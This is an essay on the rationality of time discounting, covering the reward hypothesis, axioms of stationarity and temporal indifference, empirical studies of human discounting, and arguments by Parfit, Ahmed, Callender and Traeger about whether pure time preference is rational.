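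The theorem also confirms that this kind of memory can't fix a violation of independence. An agent that finds any chance of a negative return equally unacceptable prefers a return of 1 to a return of −1, but is indifferent between a sure −1 and a fair coin toss between 1 and −1. No reward based on the stock can express this ranking. In tasks that end and have no discounting, a program can still find the best policy if it tracks the whole distribution of returns. A program may therefore be able to pursue a goal even when the reward hypothesis fails for it.

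### Does enough memory make the axiom empty?

The reward we gave each of the three kinds of dinner is the change that dinner makes to the value of the history before it. We could calculate such rewards for any agent whose preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, as Bowling and colleagues noted when they called this version of the reward hypothesis trivial. If every event records its entire past, no event can occur after two different pasts. The timing axiom then compares only prospects that follow the same past, and we can always measure their values from that point. Prepending the event leaves every difference in value unchanged, so the axiom holds with a factor of 1 for every agent.

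The defence can be tested only if we limit the memory before looking at the preferences. With one night's memory, the diner should value French, Mexican and French at 10 + 9 + 10 = 29. If she values the sequence at 25, because French food two nights earlier still spoils the third dinner, one night's memory is too short. We could add another night, but each added night removes some of the predictions that made the axiom testable.

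We could also limit redescription to differences that a person could reasonably care about. A tired palate would qualify, but the mere fact that a dinner happens on day 101 might not. This reading of the axiom seems right to me, but it makes the axiom of little use for judging which preferences are reasonable, because we must decide what is reasonable before we can apply it.

### What people actually choose

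In 2002, Frederick and colleagues reviewed the evidence on human discounting and concluded that the discounted model "has little empirical support", a phrase Pitis quotes. In one study they describe, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent.

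A constant discount factor can still fit these answers if we adjust the utility of money. With a factor of 0.98 per month, $50 would need 1.27 times the utility of $15, and $100 would need about 11 times the utility of $15. More plausibly, people don't apply a constant factor.

A survey by George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, which the review also covers, bears more directly on complementarity. People planned dinners for several weekends. When all the other dinners were at home, a large majority saved a fancy French dinner for a later weekend instead of having it on the first. When the last weekend already included a lobster dinner, only about half did so. No set of rewards and factors fits the choices of the people who switched, even if every event has its own factor. Both plans have the same dinners before the last weekend, in a different order, so the last weekend has the same weight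 in each, and adding the lobster must raise the value of both plans equally.

None of this settles what is rational. Pitis expects people to violate sound axioms regularly because their time and attention are limited, and Bowling and colleagues distinguish people's goals from what they do to pursue them. But these points don't justify dismissing every violation as a mistake. Someone who demanded $20 next month in place of $15 today might be embarrassed to learn the annual rate, but a person who prefers to spread out two good dinners could hear the whole argument for the axiom and still have that preference.

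## Is it rational to care less about later rewards?

An agent can satisfy every axiom of the Markov Reward Theorem and still give each day half the weight of the day before. Such preferences are consistent, but we can ask whether they are reasonable for a person who cares less about their own later rewards, or for a society that gives less weight to people who live later. We can also ask whether axioms could settle either question.

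Even if people may discount their own future, it doesn't follow that a government may discount other people's. Someone who neglects their own old age suffers the consequences, but a government that discounts the future can harm people who had no say. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, a harm 150 years away counts for about 1/84 as much as the same harm today. Traeger (2012) recounts in *Once Upon a Time Preference* that Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used a rate close to zero on ethical grounds, and its estimate of the social cost of carbon was ten times William Nordhaus's. Nordhaus showed that the assumptions about discounting drove the result.

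### What remains when we remove other reasons

Most reasons for wanting something sooner have little to do with time itself. *Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed, 2018) lists three reasons to prefer $100 now to $100 in a year: we could invest the money, we may be richer by then and need it less, and we may not live to spend it. None of these applies to well-being that is certain to arrive. We can't earn interest on a pleasant evening, and if two evenings will be equally good for us, we can't need the later one less. Someone who still cares more about the earlier evening has a pure time preference.

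The economist W. S. Jevons tried to separate these reasons in 1871. Callender explains in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that Jevons multiplied the utility of a little more consumption by its probability and by a further factor for its distance in time. Suppose someone has two slices of cake. The first slice eaten on any day is worth 10, and a second slice on the same day is worth 6. A slice saved for tomorrow has a 0.8 chance of still being there, so saving it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. That is more than the 6 from eating it today, so it is better to save it. But if the person also multiplies tomorrow's pleasure by 0.7 because it is later, saving the slice is worth only 5.6, and they eat both today. Jevons thought that a person of perfect good sense would allow for the risk of losing the slice but not for the delay itself.

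### The case for neutrality

Many philosophers have agreed with Jevons. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that our feelings next year should matter to us as much as our feelings next minute, if we could be equally sure of them. John Rawls wrote in 1971 that it is not rational to care more or less about something merely because it comes earlier or later.

1. If two experiences would be equally good for a person and are equally certain, a difference in their dates gives the person no reason to care more about one of them.
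2. It is irrational to care more about one experience than another without a reason.
3. Pure time preference is therefore irrational.

Meghan Sullivan called this the non-arbitrariness argument in 2018. One of Derek Parfit's examples illustrates it. He imagined a man who cares about his pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he knows the agony will hurt just as much as it would on any other day. Most people find this irrational. A neutralist, who thinks dates in themselves don't matter, will ask why "it's not until next year" is any better than "it's on a Tuesday" as a reason to care less.

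People rarely have only one reason for a preference. Someone may put off a visit to the dentist partly because the surgery is busy this week and partly because later pain seems to matter less. Callender (2022) reports in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* that Preston Greene argues a preference is objectionable even if it rests only partly on pure time preference. On this view, we can criticise the patient for giving later pain less weight, even though the busy surgery is also a reason to wait.

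The second premise is easier to attack than the first. Suppose you can use an opera ticket this month or next month, and the performances are equally good. You have no reason to choose one over the other, but it would be silly to miss both. Callender accepts that an arbitrary preference is permissible in a case like this.

A neutralist can reply that discounting, unlike a tie-breaker, can make you choose the smaller pleasure. If you multiply next month's pleasure by 0.9, you will choose a performance worth 91 this month over one worth 100 next month. You then lose 9 because of a difference in timing that, by the first premise, doesn't matter. This seems to me a good answer to the opera example, but it won't persuade someone who rejects the first premise and thinks that coming sooner is itself worth something.

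Some neutralists have tried to explain why we discount. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing about saving in 1928, traced pure time preference to weakness of imagination, and the economist A. C. Pigou compared it to looking through a faulty telescope. If they are right, we have a reason to distrust the preference. But their explanations don't cover everyone, because a person might picture next year's toothache as vividly as tomorrow's and still prefer to have it next year.

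### The case for leaving people to their preferences

On a view that goes back to David Hume, reason doesn't tell us what to care about. Its supporters can argue as follows.

1. Reason can criticise a preference only if it depends on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other preferences.
2. A person can discount by a constant factor without any false belief and without any such conflict.
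3. Reason therefore doesn't forbid pure time preference.

The second premise is hard to deny. An exponential discounter can know exactly how much next year's pain will hurt, and never goes back on a plan just because time has passed. The argument therefore depends on the first premise. The best objection to it is that the man who ignores future Tuesdays passes the same test. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and may plan his weeks with perfect consistency. Someone who accepts the first premise must say, as some philosophers do, that his preference is strange but not irrational. Anyone who finds that too hard to believe needs another explanation of why an impatient person is more rational than he is.

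A different argument against neutrality appeals to our attitude to the past. Parfit imagined a patient who wakes up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. The patient either had a long, painful operation yesterday or will have a much shorter one tomorrow. Many people would hope they had the long operation, because it would be over. If this hope is rational, when a pain occurs can matter. *Pure and Impure Time Preferences* draws on recent empirical work to argue that people's pure time preferences vary more than was once thought, so we shouldn't assume that everyone would share this hope.

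The example gives little support to ordinary impatience. The patient cares whether the pain is still to come, not how far away it is. Someone could be relieved that an operation is over and still give equal weight to every future day. The exponential formula also describes the patient's preference badly. If we extend it backwards with a factor of 0.9 per day, a pain ten days ago counts for 2.87 times as much as one today. Economists usually leave out the past because we can't change it. That is sensible when someone is deciding how much to save, but it leaves their model unable to explain why the patient hopes the pain is already over.

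### Weaker ties to a later self

Parfit also gave an argument for caring less about the distant future. It doesn't rely on the date being a reason, so he could accept everything the neutralist says about dates.

1. My reasons for special concern about my own future depend partly on how strongly my present mind is connected to my mind at that time, through memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character.
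2. These connections usually become weaker over longer periods.
3. It can be rational to care less about something when one of the grounds for caring about it is weaker.
4. It can therefore be rational to care less about my further future.

This argument would not justify pure time preference in the strictest sense, which excludes discounting because the person has changed. If someone slept for ten years and woke with every memory and trait intact, the argument would give them no reason to discount the day after waking. It is still perhaps the most persuasive reason to think that a person can rationally care less about old age than about next week.

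Ahmed accepts the premises for the sake of argument and asks what pattern of discounting they would imply. His main point is that different connections fade at different rates. He compares a person's mind to a lump with equal numbers of polonium and uranium atoms. The lump loses atoms quickly at first, because polonium decays fast, and slowly later, when nearly all the remaining atoms are uranium.

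In his example, a woman called Alice has two kinds of connections, memories and character traits, which have equal weight. Each day she loses half of her memories and a fifth of her character traits. These rates are far too high for a real person, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Days ahead | Memories left | Traits left | Overall connection | Ratio to the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
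| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.445 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 0.319 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.107 | 0.054 | 0.80 |

If Alice weights each day by her connection to it, her daily discount factor rises with distance, as it did for the planner who averaged two people's weights. If she repeats this calculation each morning, she will sometimes reverse her plans.

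Ahmed uses larger changes in the factor to show how this can hurt her. Suppose that on Monday Alice values a unit of well-being on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she values it at only 0.2. She expects 60 units on each day. On Monday someone offers her 30 more on Thursday if she gives up 20 on Wednesday, and she accepts, since 30 × 0.8 is 24, which is more than 20. On Tuesday someone offers her 10 more on Wednesday if she gives up 40 on Thursday, and she accepts again, since 40 × 0.2 is 8, which is less than 10. She ends up with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

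The agent who owned the claim to 100 on day 100 could use foresight to refuse the first trade and so never face the second. Alice can't avoid the second offer this way if it will come on Tuesday whatever she does on Monday. If she refuses the first trade, she will accept the second and end up with 70 on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. By her Monday standard, that is worth 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86, while 50 on each day is worth 90. So she accepts the first trade even though she foresees accepting the second. She would do better still if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse the second trade, which would leave her with 40 on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday, worth 112.

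Parfit could reply that continuity matters as well as connection. He thought we have reason to care about anyone psychologically *continuous* with us, that is, linked to us by a chain of strong connections from day to day. Continuity doesn't fade as connection does. But if Alice gives it a fixed share of the weight, that part stays the same while the rest shrinks, so her discount factor still rises with distance. She could instead weight each day by her confidence that someone continuous with her will be there. This might give her a constant factor, but she would be discounting for the risk that she won't survive, which gives her no reason to discount days she is sure to see.

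Alice could also avoid reversals by setting her weights by calendar date. Ahmed objects that her concern for the next ten days would then depend on how long she has already lived, and that the formula would no longer include her connections to her later selves.

Ahmed concludes that the standard version of Parfit's argument can justify only a form of discounting that lets others exploit a person, and he takes this as good reason to call such discounting irrational. (Callender cites him for the opposite view, that it is rational.) Ahmed's conclusion doesn't count against a constant discount factor, since someone who discounts exponentially is never exploited the way Alice is. It also depends on treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality. Someone who denies this can keep Parfit's argument, and should then conclude that a rational person may discount non-exponentially.

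### Is exponential discounting the right standard?

Callender also concludes that non-exponential discounting is often rational, but he argues for it differently. He first builds the best argument he can for the opposite view, that a rational person who discounts must do so exponentially, by combining two ideas that usually appear separately.

1. The position of an event in time is no reason to care more or less about it, so a person's preferences should be time invariant.
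2. Others can exploit a person who reverses their preferences, so preferences should also be time consistent.
3. Preferences that are both time invariant and time consistent are stationary.
4. Given the other standard axioms, stationary preferences fit exponential discounting.

The third step is Halevy's result. Callender uses it because he thinks stationarity has little appeal of its own. For example, someone may like to alternate fish and vegetables, and adding the same meal to the start of two menus can change which one alternates, and so which one they prefer. Deriving stationarity from the first two premises at least gives us a reason to accept it.

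He then rejects both premises. Against the second, he points out that an exploiter needs to know when a person's preferences will change and at what prices they will trade, and few of us meet anyone who knows this. He also thinks it is too much to ask that our later preferences match our earlier ones. If someone said they had bought a bright orange car because they had wanted one ten years earlier, we would find this odd rather than admirably rational.

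People can change their minds for ordinary reasons. Janssens and colleagues offered people in rural Nigeria choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, then asked them again later. About 43 per cent were inconsistent. Among these, the people whose preferences were stationary, meaning that delaying both payments equally didn't change their choice, tended to be short of cash, and some had lost income unexpectedly. A person whose income has fallen has a good reason to want money sooner. But an unexpected loss is also new information, and time consistency only requires people to keep to their plans when they have learned nothing new. The study therefore gives more reason to doubt that changed answers show irrationality than to reject time consistency itself.

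Callender objects to the first premise on the grounds that we can't cleanly separate time from what happens in it. When he was young, he never filled his car's tank because he didn't expect the car to last long enough to use the fuel. A person who knows that they will age, that their tastes will change and that they won't live to be a thousand has similar reasons to value some later goods less. A neutralist will say that none of these reasons reflects a pure time preference. Callender replies that if we take away everything that comes with ageing, we may be left with the preferences of an observer outside time, which we don't recognise as our own.

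This is a fair warning to anyone measuring pure time preference in an experiment, but it is less convincing as a defence of the preference itself. We often can't tell how much of an employer's dislike of an applicant comes from prejudice and how much from a poor interview, but that doesn't make the prejudice reasonable.

Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, accepts a conditional version of Callender's view. If discounting is rationally permissible at all, Greene says, people should think that non-exponential discounting is permissible too. But a neutralist denies that discounting is rationally permissible, and takes a discount rate of zero as the standard.

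Greene's position shows a weakness in the argument for the exponential standard. If a difference in date is never a reason to care less about a reward, as Rawls claimed, then the discount factor should be 1, not just constant. If it sometimes is a reason, the first premise needs another justification. Someone who discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.9 must therefore hold that the delay between two rewards matters but the calendar date doesn't, and it is hard to see why the date would be arbitrary if the delay isn't.

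In his 2022 chapter, Callender distinguishes an event's relation to the present from its calendar date. An exponential discounter can ignore both, because their choice between two rewards depends only on the size of the rewards and the time between them. Callender concludes that exponential discounting is a form of temporal neutrality and that philosophers and economists disagree less than they seem to. But he concedes in a note that one could also ask people to ignore the time between rewards, which would rule out discounting altogether. This stricter reading of neutrality fits Rawls's words better, since he said that being *earlier or later* is no reason to care more or less about something.

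### What temporal γ-indifference leaves open

None of these disputes depends on temporal γ-indifference, because the axiom neither requires impatience nor forbids it. The axiom holds for an agent that gives every event a factor of 1 and for an agent that gives every event a factor of 0.5. The second agent gives a reward ten steps away less than a thousandth of the weight it gives an immediate one, which Jevons would have thought absurd.

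The even-odds version of the axiom requires more than neutrality about dates, so a neutralist can't defend it just by saying that a rational person shouldn't mind which of two equally likely prospects comes later. The raffle buyer, who wants to win at least one prize, doesn't mind the order of the tickets, yet a ticket with a 0.3 chance of winning has a factor of 0.7. This buyer violates the even-odds version without having any pure time preference.

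To isolate pure time preference, we need an event that only takes up time. For the raffle buyer, a ticket with no chance of winning has a factor of 1, so putting it before any other prospect doesn't change that prospect's value. An impatient agent has a factor below 1 even for such an event. We can use this difference to identify impatience in a person's choices, but not to judge whether those choices are wrong.

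### Can attitudes to risk rule out impatience?

Traeger argues that axioms can rule out a pure time preference for anyone who satisfies some standard conditions on choice and has a common attitude to risk. He adopts Roy Harrod's 1948 remark that discounting utility is a polite name for the conquest of reason by passion, and says his theorem makes this literally true.

He considers a person with a finite planning horizon who faces both sure programmes and gambles. His premises are as follows.

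1. The person's preferences at each date satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
2. The value of a sure programme is a sum, with one term for each period.
3. The person is time consistent.
4. The passage of time alone doesn't change how the person ranks gambles. Traeger calls this *risk stationarity*.
5. The person doesn't care when uncertainty ends, if they can't use the news.
6. The person dislikes risk in the total welfare of a programme.

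From these, Traeger proves that the person gives equal weight to the welfare of every period.

The sixth premise is the unusual one. In his example, someone likes two jobs equally, each lasting two years. One has a short holiday each year, and the other has a long holiday in the first year and none in the second. The person could instead take a fair coin toss that gives a long holiday followed by a short one on heads, and a short holiday followed by none on tails. The toss offers the same welfare on average as either job, but it could leave them much better or much worse off. A person who prefers either job to the toss satisfies the premise. The ordinary discounted model excludes this preference because it ranks gambles by their average discounted welfare.

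Such a person can't also discount, as a numerical example shows. Suppose an agent adds up welfare with a discount factor of 0.5 and ranks gambles by the expected value of 1 − 2⁻ᵂ, where W is the discounted total. A fair toss between totals of 2 and 0 has an expected utility of 0.375, which makes it as good as a sure total of 0.68. If an empty period comes before both options, the toss is between 1 and 0, with an expected utility of 0.25, and the sure total is 0.34, with a utility of 0.21, so the agent now prefers the toss. Discounting has made the stakes smaller, and the agent minds small risks less than large ones. Its ranking has changed because of a delay that affected both options equally, which breaks the fourth premise.

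The agent could try to keep its ranking by judging the toss at the moment the coin lands. It would then value a toss next period at 0.68 and discount this to 0.34. But if the coin lands now and the prizes still arrive next period, the agent faces an equal chance of discounted totals of 1 and 0, which is as good as a sure 0.42. It would therefore give up to 0.08 to have the coin tossed early, even though it can't use the result. This preference breaks the fifth premise. If the discount factor is 1, an empty period doesn't change the stakes, and both problems disappear.

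The fifth premise seems reasonable, at least for a government that would have to spend public money on useless news. A person might pay to end the suspense, but we can treat the suspense as an event with its own reward. The agent in the example would pay even though it feels no suspense.

The sixth premise, that a person dislikes risk in their total welfare, describes a taste. Traeger reports that in several dozen audiences of economists he has never found more agreement on an axiom. But he doesn't show that rationality requires this dislike, and someone without it can satisfy the other five premises with any positive discount factor. The theorem therefore shows that the dislike conflicts with impatience, but not which of the two to give up. An impatient person could take it as a reason to be neutral about risk in the total. Traeger answers that this position would be precarious, because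 even the slightest aversion to such risk would make their impatience untenable.

The fourth premise raises a deeper difficulty, because an agent can discount, dislike risk and remain time consistent if it judges every gamble by its effect on the total as seen from the first day. Later stakes are smaller when discounted back to that day, so the agent becomes more willing to take the same gamble as time passes. Traeger objects that the agent would in effect use a different model of choice in each period, and that making choices depend explicitly on the calendar is arbitrary. He may be right, but his objection is very close to the neutralist's complaint that mere dates shouldn't matter. Traeger presents his result as a demand of rationality that needs no ethical axioms. It does avoid any claim about fairness between generations, but it still depends on a disputed view about whether a date can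 be a reason to choose differently.

The second premise rules out the diner who wanted variety. Traeger responds by including habits in the description of each period, which again raises the problem of how much of the past a description may contain. He adds that the conflict arises even for people without such habits, so a theory that also covers them can't avoid it.

The finite horizon matters because an undiscounted total may not converge if the future is endless. Traeger doesn't think assuming a finite horizon is a serious limitation, because after some point we can no longer tell how our actions will change the future, and a future that two plans have in common doesn't affect which is better. He compares pure time preference to chipping away at the planning horizon at an arbitrary rate instead of deciding how far ahead we can see.

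Traeger's agent may still give less weight to later periods if they are more uncertain. Suppose welfare in each period averages 1 and is independent of welfare in other periods. The agent has no pure time preference and ranks gambles by the expected value of 1 − 2⁻ᵂ, as before.

| Welfare in the period | Average | Equally good sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 or 1.5, equally likely | 1 | 0.915 |
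| 0 or 2, equally likely | 1 | 0.678 |

If these are three successive periods, the agent seems to discount the second by about 8 per cent and the third by about 32 per cent. This discounting comes from uncertainty, so a policy that makes the third period less uncertain also gives it more weight. In the ordinary discounted model, the weight on a later period stays the same however much we learn about it. Traeger therefore expects his approach to favour projects that limit climate change, because they make the distant future less uncertain as well as better on average.

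### The founders' doubts and the authority of axioms

The economists who developed the discounted model were less confident in it than many who came later. In a 1937 passage that Callender quotes, Samuelson strongly doubted that economists could learn much by studying a person who fits his model. He also denied that utility in the model had any connection with welfare, and thought it ridiculous to base ethical judgements about policy on the model. Ramsey used discounting in his mathematics but didn't regard it as rational. In 1960 Koopmans derived a positive rate of time preference for an endless future, but Traeger, citing a 1963 paper by Koopmans, lists him among the economists who argued for a rate of zero.

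According to Callender, a model with such origins became a standard of rationality in two steps. Strotz's result on consistency first gave it a justification. The representation theorems then made it look like expected utility theory, which many people already regarded as a guide to rational choice. A 2016 textbook calls Fishburn and Rubinstein's axioms the "axioms of rationality for time discounting".

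An axiomatic derivation can persuade people who haven't asked whether its axioms fit the case. Fishburn and Rubinstein's axioms concern single payments at known dates and are compatible with any discount factor between 0 and 1, so they don't determine how to weigh a lifetime of consumption. More seriously, one of the axioms states that a positive sum is better if it comes sooner. If the axioms described rationality, Sidgwick's ideal person would be irrational by definition. The theorem assumes impatience, so it can't give us a reason to be impatient.

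But we can see this only because the axioms are written down. When Samuelson multiplied utility by a power of a discount factor, he combined impatience, constancy and additivity in a single expression. The axioms separate them, so a neutralist can reject impatience and keep stationarity, while someone who wants variety can keep impatience and reject additivity. Callender defends his own derivation of stationarity in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* on similar grounds. He thinks the argument can be contested, and contests it himself, but says that stating it cleanly helps us understand what might be objectionable.

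Traeger's theorem is useful in the same way to someone who rejects its conclusion. An impatient person who dislikes risk in their total welfare now knows that they must also be willing to pay for news they can't use, let their attitude to gambles change with the date, or give up another of Traeger's premises. They may find one of these easy to accept. But if they think a pleasure matters less just because it comes later, no theorem will settle their disagreement with a neutralist, since each can reject any axiom that implies the other's view.
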